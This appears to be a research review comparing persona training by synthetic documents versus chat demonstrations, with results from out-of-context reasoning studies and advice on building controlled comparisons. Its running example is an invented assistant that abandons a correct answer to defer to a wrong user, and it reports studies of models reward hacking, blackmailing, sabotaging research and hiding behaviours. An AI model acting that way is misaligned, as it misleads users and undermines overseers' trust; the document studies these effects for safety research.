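# Training a model's persona by description or by demonstration: what controlled comparisons show

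## What does it mean to train a persona by description or by demonstration?

A large language model learns to continue text, and it can continue a conversation in the voice of a pedant, a flatterer or a cautious clerk. A developer who turns the model into an assistant has to choose which character the assistant will have. That character is the model's persona. It consists of traits, which are dispositions such as avoiding risk or deferring to users.

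A user can change a model's persona for one conversation by writing a prompt. Character training changes the model's weights, so the persona appears without such a prompt. In *Crafting Model Character and Products*, Lambert says that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, added character training with Claude 3, and he describes the practice as largely unexplored in public research as of mid-2026. The training text can either describe the assistant or show it at work.

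### One trait, written both ways

Deference to users is a convenient example, since Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained models to have it by both routes. Suppose that a firm wants an assistant called Calder to defer to its users even when they are wrong. An invented news item might run:

> Calder, the assistant that Westmark released this spring, rarely stands by its answers when users disagree. Our reviewers asked it which sea the Danube flows into, and it correctly answered the Black Sea. When they insisted it was the Baltic, Calder withdrew the answer and apologised. "It gives way to users even when they are plainly wrong," one reviewer said.

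An invented chat can show the same incident. A user asks Calder which sea the Danube flows into, and Calder answers the Black Sea. The user writes, "No, it's the Baltic." Calder replies, "You're right, and I'm sorry for the mistake. The Danube flows into the Baltic."

Training on text like the news item is description training. In the news item, a reviewer states the rule, attributes it to Calder and extends it from rivers to any case in which the user is wrong, but Calder never addresses a user. Training on chat transcripts in which the assistant shows the trait is demonstration training. The chat contains only Calder's behavior, without the word "defer" or any indication that the exchange is typical of Calder.

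Description training is usually synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which is further training on articles, reports, posts and similar documents that a language model has written. Researchers generate these documents in bulk because nobody has published real ones about an invented trait. For *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers wrote an account of a fictional world and 11 key facts about it, then generated 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type. A model then wrote between one and ten documents from each of the 33,000 ideas.

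Demonstration training usually means supervised finetuning (SFT) on chat transcripts, in which a model learns to reproduce given responses. The distinction between the labels "SDF" and "SFT" is a convention, because SDF also trains a model to reproduce given text. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an account of safety training at Anthropic, uses "SDF" for documents in the style of pretraining data and "SFT" for chat-formatted transcripts, some of which show the assistant using software tools.

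### What the model learns to predict

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens before it. Training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. For a document of $T$ tokens, the quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is

$$L_{\text{document}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

With chat transcripts, developers often keep only the terms that belong to the assistant's words. If $A$ is the set of positions those words occupy, the loss becomes

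$$L_{\text{chat}} = -\sum_{t \in A} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Loss-bearing tokens are the tokens included in the sum. In the news item, every token bears loss, from the firm's name to the reviewer's verdict. In the chat, only the tokens in Calder's two replies do, including the correct first answer. The user's false claim about the Baltic is part of the context from which the model predicts Calder's second reply, but the model isn't trained to make such claims. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise computed the loss for their transcripts over only the assistant's messages.

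So the news item trains the model to produce a claim about Calder wherever one would fit, and the chat trains it to give way just after a user has insisted. Because of the masking, documents and transcripts of equal length also contain different numbers of tokens that count toward the loss, which is one reason matching their training budgets takes some care.

### Where the training falls

Pretraining on a very large body of text first produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave as an assistant. SFT on chat transcripts then teaches it the assistant's role. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows, in which the model generates responses and a reward signal makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Midtraining comes between pretraining and chat training, and documents about the assistant fit naturally there. Model spec midtraining, for example, uses documents about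 the developer's written specification of the assistant.

Kutasov and colleagues followed this order in most of their experiments. They trained a base model on documents, then finetuned it on a small, general set of chat transcripts to adapt it to the chat format rather than teach any particular behaviour. In some runs they added RL. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used documents, chat and RL in the same sequence, but started from gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model that OpenAI had already finished and released. A study can therefore use SDF or midtraining without the other, since SDF is a kind of text and midtraining is a stage of training.

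The point in training at which a model sees the documents can matter a good deal. A team at Google DeepMind spent weeks midtraining Gemini 3 Flash without getting positive results, and often saw severe losses of capability. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, the team speculates that starting from a pretrained checkpoint helped, because document training on a finished assistant can remove chat skills the model has already learned. Whatever a model learns from documents at midtraining must also survive the chat stage, which can have a strong effect. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions whose training stopped after SFT, and finds their scores on safety tests remarkably similar.

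### From text to conduct

It is not obvious why training on articles about Calder should make a model act like Calder. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, text about the Assistant helps determine which character the model simulates. This would be a case of out-of-context reasoning, in which facts in a model's training data change its behaviour even though the prompt does not mention them. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested for this effect with documents that discussed reward hacking (earning a high score while defeating the intent of the request) but contained no examples of it. In one of their most capable models, documents that portrayed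 Claude as prone to reward hacking raised its rate from 4.7% to 9.1%, and documents that portrayed Claude as not doing it lowered the rate to 3.5%. Both sets used the relevant keywords about equally often, so vocabulary alone can hardly explain the difference. The work is preliminary and the shifts are small, and those that remained after realistic chat training and RL were weaker still. The transfer also depends on the model treating the character in the documents as itself. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written statement of the character it wants Claude to have, and the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

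An example has the opposite weakness, because the same behaviour can fit many rules. The Danube chat is consistent with deferring to users, but also with deferring only about geography, or with apologising whenever somebody writes "No". More transcripts help to identify the intended rule only if they differ in the right respects. To teach "appropriate agency", the Google DeepMind team generated examples in which the assistant asked for clarification of underspecified questions. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even of "What is 1+1?". Demonstrations can also have too little effect. Kutasov and colleagues finetuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant passed up an unethical way to reach its goal, in scenarios very similar to those of the test. The average rate of misconduct over three tests (blackmail, research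 sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

### Formats between the two

Researchers rarely work with formats as pure as the news item and the chat. Calder's deference could take at least five forms:

| Format | Calder's deference in that format | Trait stated in the text? | Trait acted out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article or report | A journalist writes that Calder gives way to users | Yes | Only as reported |
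| Narrated story | Calder hears the user insist, doubts itself and yields, and the narrator gives its reasons | Often | Yes, outside a chat |
| Statement of values in chat | A user asks how Calder handles disagreement, and it answers that it accepts the user's view | Yes, in the first person | No |
| Demonstration from a prompted model | Calder yields about the Danube; a prompt, since deleted, had told the model writing the reply to defer | No | Yes |
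| Demonstration without such a prompt | Calder yields about the Danube | No | Yes |

The stories that Kutasov and colleagues used are formatted as documents, and the model trains on them as it would on a news item. Their content is close to demonstrations, because a character faces a situation and acts. Unlike most transcripts, the stories also narrate the character's inner state and how it reaches a decision.

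Statements of values in chat reverse the combination, pairing the form of a chat with the content of a description. Kutasov and colleagues produced them by having Claude write, for each document, a user question that a lightly reworded version of the document would answer. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports related experiments, in which the researchers trained models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative beliefs and also studied SDF on factual documents.

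The fourth format comes from context distillation, which trains a model to respond without a prompt the way it or another model responds with a description in the prompt. The technique dates to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021 and Snell and colleagues in 2022. In a recent example, Khursheed and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write questions to which one of the rules in a short constitution applied. gpt-oss-20b then answered the questions with the whole constitution in its prompt. The researchers discarded answers and reasoning that departed from the constitution, deleted the prompt, and trained gpt-oss-20b on what remained. Sheshadri and colleagues instead prompted a version of Claude to act out the trait and trained a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, on the transcripts.

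A good part of published demonstration training therefore starts from a description. This seems to be true in commercial practice too. Lambert quotes Amanda Askell, who worked on Claude's character at Anthropic, describing the process there. She wrote out the traits, and the model generated questions relevant to each one, answered them, and ranked its answers by how well they fitted the trait. In cases like these, the developer has a description with either method. The methods differ in whether the model is trained on the description itself or only on replies shaped by it.

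### What would count as success

Researchers check for a trait in two ways. In a self-report probe, they ask the model about its traits, values or habits, with questions such as "When a user contradicts you and is wrong, what do you usually do?" In a behavioural probe, they put the model in a situation where the trait would change what it does, without naming the trait. For example, a user might insist on the wrong deadline for a tax return, and the researcher would see whether Calder gives way.

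A model's description of itself can differ from its behavior even when nobody has trained it to have a special trait. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models multiple-choice questions about 23 aspects of how they work and found that their answers only partly matched what they did on everyday tasks. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), all 25 models rated themselves low on deference, between 1.01 and 1.98 on the questionnaire's scale. For the nine models studied more closely, self-descriptions were unrelated or negatively related to human ratings of their behavior on every factor except verbosity. A model that denies being deferential may therefore still defer, which a researcher relying only on self-reports would miss.

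Description training makes the problem worse because it trains the model on the same kind of statements that a self-report probe is meant to elicit. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* describes models that recalled the documents' content well under direct questioning but whose reasoning and actions in other tests did not change. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied implanted facts rather than traits, and found that synthetic document finetuning often, but not always, produces genuine belief.

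Developers need to know which format, or which mixture, produces a trait that the model states accurately, acts on in new situations and keeps under pressure. That pressure may come from a user who argues, an auditor who tries to draw out a hidden habit, or later training that rewards the opposite conduct. Mixtures are already common. Kutasov and colleagues have the impression that teaching principles and demonstrating conduct together works best, and both the Google DeepMind team and Khursheed and colleagues trained on documents first and chat afterwards. But when a model has been trained on both descriptions and demonstrations, experimenters can't tell from its final behaviour which of them supplied the trait. To find out, they have to train separate models for the same trait, one on each kind of text, and give both the same tests.

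## What did the first controlled tests find?

Between 2023 and 2025, three groups of researchers tested whether a description can change a model's behaviour at all, not which format works better. They compared models trained on descriptions with models that had not seen them.

### Chatbots known only from descriptions

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented seven chatbots, each with one simple task, such as Pangolin, which answers in German. They finetuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model, on descriptions of the chatbots. Then they gave it a chatbot's name and a question, without mentioning the task. To answer as Pangolin, the model had to connect the name with the description and act on it without writing out any reasoning. This tested the model's out-of-context reasoning.

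In the simplest version, the model was trained on one sentence describing each chatbot, repeated 300 times. It got at most 6% of the test questions right, against 2% before training, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise in the grading of one task. They then had ChatGPT rephrase each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and checked by hand that no version contained an example of the behaviour. Training on these rephrasings raised accuracy to 17%.

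The researchers also added descriptions of three other chatbots, with 50 example exchanges for each, so that the model could learn that a chatbot's description predicts its replies. None of these examples demonstrated the seven behaviours under test. With both paraphrases and demonstrations, accuracy reached 37% on the standard test prompt, 42% on a prompt in the same format as the demonstrations, and 5% on the least favourable prompt. Demonstrations without paraphrases left accuracy at the baseline.

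The 37% average hides large differences between tasks:

| Chatbot | Described behaviour | GPT-3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Answers everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% |
| Raccoon | Gives the antonym of an adjective | 70% |
| Aardvark | Gives a country's international calling code | 60% |
| Narwhal | States whether a text is positive or negative | 10% |
| Kakapo | Extracts the name from a text | 10% |
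| Pangolin | Answers in German | 0% |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0% |

Quokka's task only requires the model to repeat a sentence from the descriptions. Narwhal's task has two possible answers, so guessing would get about half right. GPT-3's score of 10% suggests that it seldom attempted the task. The zero for Pangolin depends on the prompt. With a different wording, GPT-3 models answered most questions in German, even in a harder test. In that test, the prompt identified the chatbot only by its maker or another attribute, and the model had to combine two documents. But across all seven tasks, the best model scored only 9% on the harder test.

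The models recalled descriptions more easily than they acted on them. Given enough data, even the smallest could answer newly worded questions about what a chatbot did. Accuracy at behaving like the chatbot rose with model size, from 10% for the smallest GPT-3 model to 37% for the largest. A researcher who only asked the models about Pangolin would have greatly overestimated the effect of the training.

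A description can also affect what a model learns later. Berglund and colleagues finetuned LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, on the full dataset, and a control model on the same data without the descriptions of Pangolin. They then used RL to train both models on requests for film reviews in Pangolin's name. The reward was up to 1 point for a positive tone and a further 10 points for writing in German, which the prompts never mentioned. After 500 steps, the model trained on the descriptions replied in German 88% of the time, and its average reward reached 9.16. The control model never found the bonus, and its average reward levelled off at 0.94. In the earlier test, LLaMA-7B had answered in German as Pangolin only 9% of the time, so a tendency too weak to notice in ordinary use may still be strong enough for RL to amplify.

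Later work suggests that this delayed effect matters more than the immediate one. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) invented three characters, each with two distinctive behaviours, and wrote 1,000 documents about each character. One of them, Ducky, explains science as a rubber duck would and discourages people from having human friends. They trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on the documents and tested them on questions that did not name the character. The models never or almost never showed either behaviour. Next they trained the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the two behaviours (for Ducky, the rubber-duck explanations). The other behaviour then appeared in 23% to 93% of responses, depending on the character and the model. It never appeared in models that had the same chat training without the documents.

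The chat data had to show a behaviour that the documents attributed to the character. When Hahm and colleagues trained the Qwen model on similar behaviours instead, such as a love of cats rather than owls, the untrained behaviour appeared in at most 10% of responses. A prompt could also replace the chat training. When the document-trained model was told to show one behaviour, the other appeared in 45% to 56% of responses.

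The near-zero rates after document training warrant some caution. For at least two of the three characters, the instructions for writing the documents included the claim that general AI assistants lack the character's interests or preferences. A model that learned this claim could be expected to behave normally until something identified it as the character. Documents that attribute a trait to the assistant itself might have a more direct effect.

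### When descriptions and examples disagree

In these experiments, no examples conflicted with the descriptions, since none showed Pangolin answering in English. In *Tell, Don't Show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) trained models on statements that conflicted with the pattern in the examples. Their most detailed experiment was about the gender of schoolteachers.

GPT-4 wrote 300 short profiles of teachers, each labelled with a country and beginning with the word "Male" or "Female". In one version, 80% of the teachers from European countries were men and 80% of those from African countries were women. A model trained on the profiles alone extended the pattern to countries the researchers had left out. For example, if Italy had been left out, the model would still predict mostly men for it.

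They then trained a second model on the same profiles plus statements about the missing countries, such as that nearly all teachers in Italy are women. They used GPT-4 to generate 200 phrasings of these statements. Each run covered six countries, two each from Europe, Africa and Asia. According to the statements, teachers were mostly male in one country on each continent and mostly female in the other. The researchers reversed the statements and the pattern in the profiles in further runs, so that a general drift towards one gender would cancel out.

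To measure the shift, they compared the two models' log-odds of beginning a profile with "Female":

$$\text{effect} = s\left(\log\frac{p_{\text{both}}(\text{Female})}{p_{\text{both}}(\text{Male})} - \log\frac{p_{\text{profiles}}(\text{Female})}{p_{\text{profiles}}(\text{Male})}\right)$$

$p_{\text{both}}$ is the probability from the model trained on profiles and statements, and $p_{\text{profiles}}$ is the probability from the model trained on profiles alone. The sign $s$ is $+1$ if the statements describe the country's teachers as women and $-1$ if they describe them as men. A positive effect means the prediction moved towards the statements.

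For the largest GPT-3 model, the average effect was 0.52, which would raise the predicted share of women from 20% to about 30%. Predictions that fully reflected the statements would put the share at roughly 90%. The effect on Llama-2 7B was 1.46, enough to raise 20% to about 52%.

These shifts might have come from word association. If "female" often appears near "Italy" in the training text, a model may produce "Female" after "Italy" without having learned anything about Italian teachers. Meinke and Evans reduced this risk from the start by phrasing about half the statements negatively, so that a claim about women often mentioned men. They also ran four variants that made word matching less useful:

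| Variant | Effect, GPT-3 175B | Effect, Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 0.52 | 1.46 |
| Test prompt names the capital city, not the country | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Statements name only large cities, and the test prompt names the country | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Statements use "men" and "women" but never "male" or "female" | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| Profile gives the teacher's name before the gender | not run | 0.87 |

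The effect shrank in every variant but did not disappear, and nearly all the results were statistically significant. The variant with the name first is demanding because the model has to express the statement by choosing a woman's name before it reaches the word "Female". Word matching may explain part of the original effect, but it cannot easily explain the effect that remains.

Model size made little difference. The effect rose only from 0.31 in the smallest GPT-3 model, which has 0.4 billion parameters, to 0.52 in the largest, which has over 400 times as many, and it was smaller in Llama-2 13B than in Llama-2 7B. Meinke and Evans had expected larger models to rely more on descriptions, because accuracy rose with size in the chatbot experiments, but they found no strong evidence of this.

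Another of their experiments is closer to character training. They finetuned Llama-2 7B Chat on conversations in which the assistant helped with broken objects but refused to give medical advice. They also included statements that chatbots should answer questions about particular body parts, none of which appeared in the conversations. These statements had an average effect of 0.58, enough to raise the probability of an answer from 1% to about 1.8%. In a third domain, weather reports, statements about particular months had an effect of 0.34, but a version using odd and even years showed no effect. Despite the paper's title, the researchers concluded that descriptions influenced the models less than demonstrations did.

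A developer would rarely set up such a conflict on purpose. Meinke and Evans also mixed both kinds of data in a single round of training, whereas developers now often train on documents first and then on chats that agree with the documents. Hahm and colleagues report large effects from training in that order. Because their chats did not contradict the documents, their results do not overturn the 2023 finding that a pattern in the examples can largely outweigh a statement that contradicts it.

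### From behaviour back to the description

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested whether a model trained on descriptions of a character can also recognise that character from its behaviour. Abduction is inference to the best explanation, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it has rained. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They borrowed Pangolin and a version of Albatross that answers only "yes" or "no", always wrongly, and added Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described the chatbots but contained no examples of their behaviour.

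In one experiment, the researchers gave the trained models a conversation history in which the assistant had behaved like one of the chatbots, then asked for its name and how it behaves. After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, up from 49% with no examples. It did not reliably identify the other two chatbots, and vowel-heavy replies made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini identified none of the chatbots reliably. Both models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot, but a model can describe the behaviour by reading the conversation.

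The other experiment tested whether a description speeds up later training on the behaviour. Imran and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on answers with a growing share of words that begin with vowels, from 30–40% in the first round to over 90% in the last. The model already trained on the descriptions reached an average share of 50% after four rounds, while a control model took all seven. The researchers found no significant difference for GPT-4o mini.

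This result is weaker evidence than the RL experiment with Pangolin, although it supports the same conclusion. In that experiment, the control model had seen every other description, so only the text about Pangolin could explain the difference. Here, the control GPT-4o had no descriptive training. That training also shortened the trained model's answers, and the researchers do not know how this affected their results. They tested only one behaviour this way. They suggest that GPT-4o mini showed no effect because of its size, but this is uncertain.

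GPT-4o's self-reports soon stopped matching its behaviour. It called itself Axolotl most often after the second round. From the sixth round, it did so less often than before the vowel training began, even though its answers had become far more like Axolotl's. Imran and colleagues suggest that it may have been forgetting the earlier descriptions. If so, a description can help a model acquire a behaviour that persists even after the description fades from its self-reports.

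Hahm and colleagues have since extended the finding about later training. In their experiments, documents both sped up learning of the behaviour in the chat data and determined which other behaviour the model learned with it. The effect appeared in a model with 9 billion parameters, so it does not require a very large one.

### Why the formats were still untested against each other

By 2025 there was good evidence that descriptions can change a model's behaviour without any examples of it. But none of these experiments compared a model trained on descriptions of a trait with one trained on the same amount of demonstrations. Berglund and colleagues used 3,000 descriptions and 150 demonstrations, and the demonstrations concerned other chatbots. Imran and colleagues wrote their descriptions as questions and answers in chat format, so their data mixed the two formats. Kutasov and colleagues later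 separated content from format by converting documents into chats.

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from the RL experiment. The training data described one chatbot, Barracuda, as speaking French and included 50 demonstrations of it doing so. It described another chatbot as speaking Spanish but included no demonstrations. Before RL, Barracuda replied in French 6.1% of the time, and the other chatbot replied in Spanish about 0.01% of the time. The 50 demonstrations seem to have made a large difference, but they were added to the descriptions, the languages differed, and both rates were low.

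The traits also differed from those of a realistic persona. Answering in German is a fixed rule that applies to every question and can be checked by a program, and GPT-3 could already write German. A more realistic trait, such as deferring to users, appears only when a user disagrees, and the model has to detect the disagreement. The prompts in the tests by Berglund and colleagues also identified the chatbot to imitate, whereas a developer who trains an assistant's character wants the trait to appear when the prompt names nobody.

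## How is a fair comparison built?

A fair comparison needs control models in addition to a model trained on descriptions of a trait and one trained on demonstrations of it. Without controls, if the model trained on descriptions defers to users more often, the cause could be the format, but it could also be more training or a side effect of training on documents on any topic.

### The arms of the experiment

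An arm is one training condition in an experiment. For Calder's deference, a full experiment would have six:

| Arm | Training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | None on this trait | Measures how far the model already defers |
| Description | Documents about Calder's deference | Tests description training by itself |
| Demonstration | Chats in which Calder defers | Tests demonstration training by itself |
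| Both | Documents and chats | Tests whether one format adds to the other |
| Unrelated documents | Documents of equal length on another subject | Measures what document training does whatever its subject |
| Prompted reference | None; the description is in the prompt | Measures how far the model can show the trait without training |

The baseline matters because assistants often have a trait to some degree before they are trained to have it. The baseline should get the same prompt as the trained models. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, tested their models with a prompt that called them PRISM-4 but did not mention the hidden behaviour. A baseline tested without such a prompt could differ from the trained models partly because of the name alone.

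Untrained and control models can also reveal a poor test. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models to assign crews to trading ships in a fictional world, where a model could either follow a charter of loosely egalitarian rules or choose the cheapest crew. In an early version, the charter did not always settle the choice. Models then chose the cheapest crew, so the researchers could not tell whether a model was following the charter or minimizing price. For the final version, they set the crews' prices so that a control model chose the charter's crew about as often as the cheapest one, which meant training could shift the choice in either direction.

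The arm trained on unrelated documents controls for the side effects of training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained one model on documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another on documents about urban density from a matching pipeline. On a test of compassionate reasoning, the first model scored 55.7% and the second 44.8%. Training on documents as such cannot explain the 11-point difference. Ideally, a demonstration arm has its own control, trained on unrelated chats. In the same study, generic chat training raised a base model's score on the test from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%, probably because the model got better at answering questions.

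Even one irrelevant sentence can have a large effect. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small model on worked maths problems with the final answer in a box, then checked whether it boxed its answers to other kinds of question. It boxed 10.3% of them. When each training answer began with a sentence stating that the assistant always boxes its answers, the figure rose to 94.5%. When they replaced that sentence with a remark that the question came from a larger set of problems, the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers. They have no explanation for this, and other neutral sentences had smaller effects. Without the neutral sentence as a control, they would have credited the stated rule with the whole 84-point rise.

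The subject of the unrelated documents also matters. Baines and colleagues gave their control model ordinary pretraining text, so it lacked the charter-trained model's documents about the fictional world as well as those about the charter. A third model, trained on documents about profit-maximising dispatchers in the same world, provides a stricter comparison. For Calder, the equivalent would be documents in which reviewers praise it for standing its ground.

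If the arm with both formats gets all the documents and all the chats, it has more training than either single-format arm, and any improvement may come from quantity alone. If it gets half of each, the total stays about the same, but each format has less chance to work. A researcher with enough resources would run both versions and also double the size of each single-format arm.

Many experiments put all their models through a later round of chat training, which has to be identical across arms. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses the same mixture of chat data for every pretrained checkpoint, so that later differences come from pretraining. But the answers in that mixture also express the intended persona, so even the checkpoint with ordinary pretraining learns from demonstrations. The comparison therefore measures what persona pretraining adds to demonstrations, not what it does alone.

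Including a prompted reference helps avoid crediting training with something a prompt could do. In *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, Krabbe and Shi (2026) finetuned two small models on posts and dialogues labelled by personality. The finetuned models were no better at playing different personalities than the original models.

The same model should also write the training text for every arm. In the work by Brazilek and Tidmarsh, documents written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a compassion score of 46.7%, while documents written by Grok-4-Fast from the same templates led to 37.3%. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, but a gap of that size could easily be mistaken for an effect of format.

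### What can be matched?

The description and demonstration arms should get "the same amount" of training, which could mean at least seven things. A researcher could match the total number of tokens, the number of tokens that count toward the loss, the number of examples, the number of distinct scenarios, the number of optimiser steps (updates to the model's weights), the amount of information about the trait, or how strongly the trait is installed after training.

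Suppose the description arm has 1,000 documents of 500 tokens. All 500,000 tokens bear loss. The chats for the demonstration arm average 800 tokens, of which 300 are the assistant's, and only those 300 bear loss. The table shows what happens under three matching rules, with one pass through the data in batches of eight:

| Training set | Examples | Total tokens | Loss-bearing tokens | Optimiser steps |
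|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 125 |
| Chats, matched on total tokens | 625 | 500,000 | 187,500 | 79 |
| Chats, matched on examples | 1,000 | 800,000 | 300,000 | 125 |
| Chats, matched on loss-bearing tokens | 1,667 | about 1,334,000 | about 500,000 | 209 |

Matching total tokens leaves the demonstration arm with 37.5% of the description arm's loss-bearing tokens. Matching loss-bearing tokens gives it nearly 2.7 times as many tokens in total. No number of chats $N$ can satisfy both rules, since that would require

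$$800N = 500{,}000 \quad \text{and} \quad 300N = 500{,}000.$$

A researcher could match the chats and documents in both total tokens and tokens that bear loss by training on the user's words too. But then the model would also learn to imitate the user, for example by insisting that the Danube flows into the Baltic. The researcher could instead write documents of 800 tokens and exclude 500 of them from the loss. Developers don't train on documents that way, though, so the result would be weak evidence about ordinary description training.

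The other counts are no easier to reconcile. Using batches of 13 or 14 would reduce training on the 1,667 chats to roughly 125 steps, but each step would average over more examples. Repeating the 625 chats about 2.7 times would supply the missing loss-bearing tokens but add no new scenarios. Repetition seems a poor substitute for variety, as it was for GPT-3 in the chatbot experiments.

It isn't obvious how to count the scenarios in a set of documents, because some documents recount several incidents and others none. Sheshadri and colleagues generated 3,000 scenarios for each behaviour's demonstrations, but based the documents about that behaviour on roughly ten key facts.

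Information about the trait is harder still to count. Suppose Calder might be following any of eight equally plausible rules. A document that states the right one reduces eight possibilities to one, which is three bits of information. The chat about the Danube might fit four of the rules, which is one bit. A second chat, about the Rhine, might fit the same four and add nothing, however long it is, while a chat about tax law could eliminate two more. Texts with equal numbers of tokens can therefore contain very different amounts of evidence about the trait.

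Baines and colleagues held much of this constant. For two clauses of their charter, they replaced the documents that worked through an example with the same number of tokens of general description. The language models that wrote the documents got the same instructions about document type, subject and audience in both cases. Training on the original documents had improved compliance with these clauses, and the improvement was smaller without the worked examples. Both sets consisted of documents, so a difference between documents and chats cannot explain the result. However, the two sets differ only in degree, since one of the published general descriptions still compares a crew that has three deferrals with a crew that has one.

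Researchers often match the number of examples because it is easiest to count. Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared documents with question-and-answer pairs, using about 2,500 of each. The assistant's answers averaged 74 tokens, so the pairs contained about 0.19 million loss-bearing tokens, while the documents contained 5.12 million, 27 times as many. Matching the documents' loss-bearing tokens would have taken about 69,000 pairs. The documents had a much larger effect, but Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that they cannot attribute the difference to format alone.

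Whether to match total tokens or loss-bearing tokens depends on the purpose of the experiment. A developer with a fixed computing budget should match total tokens, since the model has to process the user's words whether or not they bear loss. Someone studying how models learn may prefer to match loss-bearing tokens, although these are only a rough measure of what the data teaches. For example, De la Fuente and Conmy excluded the boxed answers from the loss but kept the rest of each response, including the sentence that stated the rule, and the model still boxed 97.4% of its answers to questions outside mathematics. A cautious researcher would train two demonstration arms, one with 625 chats and one with 1,667. If the description arm beats both, or loses to both, the conclusion doesn't depend on which matching rule is used.

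### Matching on installed strength

Installed strength is how strongly a trained model shows the trait on prompts like those in its training data. It can be measured only after training, so matching on it takes a different procedure from matching on the quantity of data. The researcher trains each arm on several dataset sizes, measures the installed strength of each resulting model, and picks one model from each arm with the same score. For example, both might defer in 60% of familiar situations. The researcher then compares the two models in unfamiliar situations.

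Comparing models that have learned a trait equally strongly helps separate how much of the trait a training method installs from how widely the trait carries over. A model that has learned a trait thoroughly will probably do better on most tests than one that has barely learned it. So if training on documents gives better results at equal budgets, it may only have installed more of the trait. If it also gives better results at equal trait strength, it has probably produced a trait that carries over more widely.

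Documents contain no prompts, so "familiar situations" has no clear meaning for the description arm. Sheshadri and colleagues scored each model on 50 scenarios from a version of the pipeline that had produced the demonstrations. These scenarios resemble the demonstration arm's training data. A description-trained model that reaches 60% on them has already generalised its trait from documents to chat, so matching the arms on this score would give the description arm an advantage in any later test of generalisation.

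Measurement error can also make two models look more closely matched than they are. With 50 independent scenarios, the measured rate for a model that truly defers 60% of the time has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Two models with identical scores could easily differ by 10 points in their true rates, so the researcher should check the match on new scenarios. Matching on strength also hides how much data each format needed, and one may have needed twenty times as much as the other. Researchers should therefore compare the formats at equal budgets as well as at equal strength.

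### Putting different tests on one scale

The format effect is the score of the description arm minus the score of the demonstration arm. It applies to one trait, one budget and one probe, so a study has many format effects rather than one. For trait $t$, budget $b$ and probe $q$,

$$F_q(t,b) = S_q^{\text{desc}}(t,b) - S_q^{\text{demo}}(t,b).$$

A positive value means that the description arm shows more of the trait.

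The interaction compares the format effect on behaviour with the format effect on self-report:

$$I(t,b) = F_{\text{behaviour}}(t,b) - F_{\text{self-report}}(t,b).$$

If descriptions mainly teach a model to talk about its trait, the interaction should be negative. It can be negative even when descriptions outperform demonstrations on both probes, as long as their advantage is larger on self-report.

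Subtracting one probe from another makes sense only if their scores are comparable, and raw scores seldom are. An untrained model may claim to be deferential half the time while rarely deferring, and a 20-point rise would then mean different things on the two probes. The remedy is to express each raw score $r$ as a share of the distance between the untrained baseline and the prompted reference:

$$S = \frac{r - r_{\text{baseline}}}{r_{\text{prompted}} - r_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

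A scaled score of 0 means no change from the baseline, and 1 means as much of the trait as a prompt produces. Invented results for Calder show the difference this can make:

| | Self-report | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | 50% | 10% |
| Prompted reference | 90% | 90% |
| Description arm, raw | 80% | 70% |
| Demonstration arm, raw | 60% | 50% |
| Format effect, raw | 20 points | 20 points |
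| Description arm, scaled | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Demonstration arm, scaled | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Format effect, scaled | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The raw scores suggest no interaction, but the scaled scores give an interaction of −0.25, because a 20-point gap covers half of the available range on self-report and only a quarter on behaviour.

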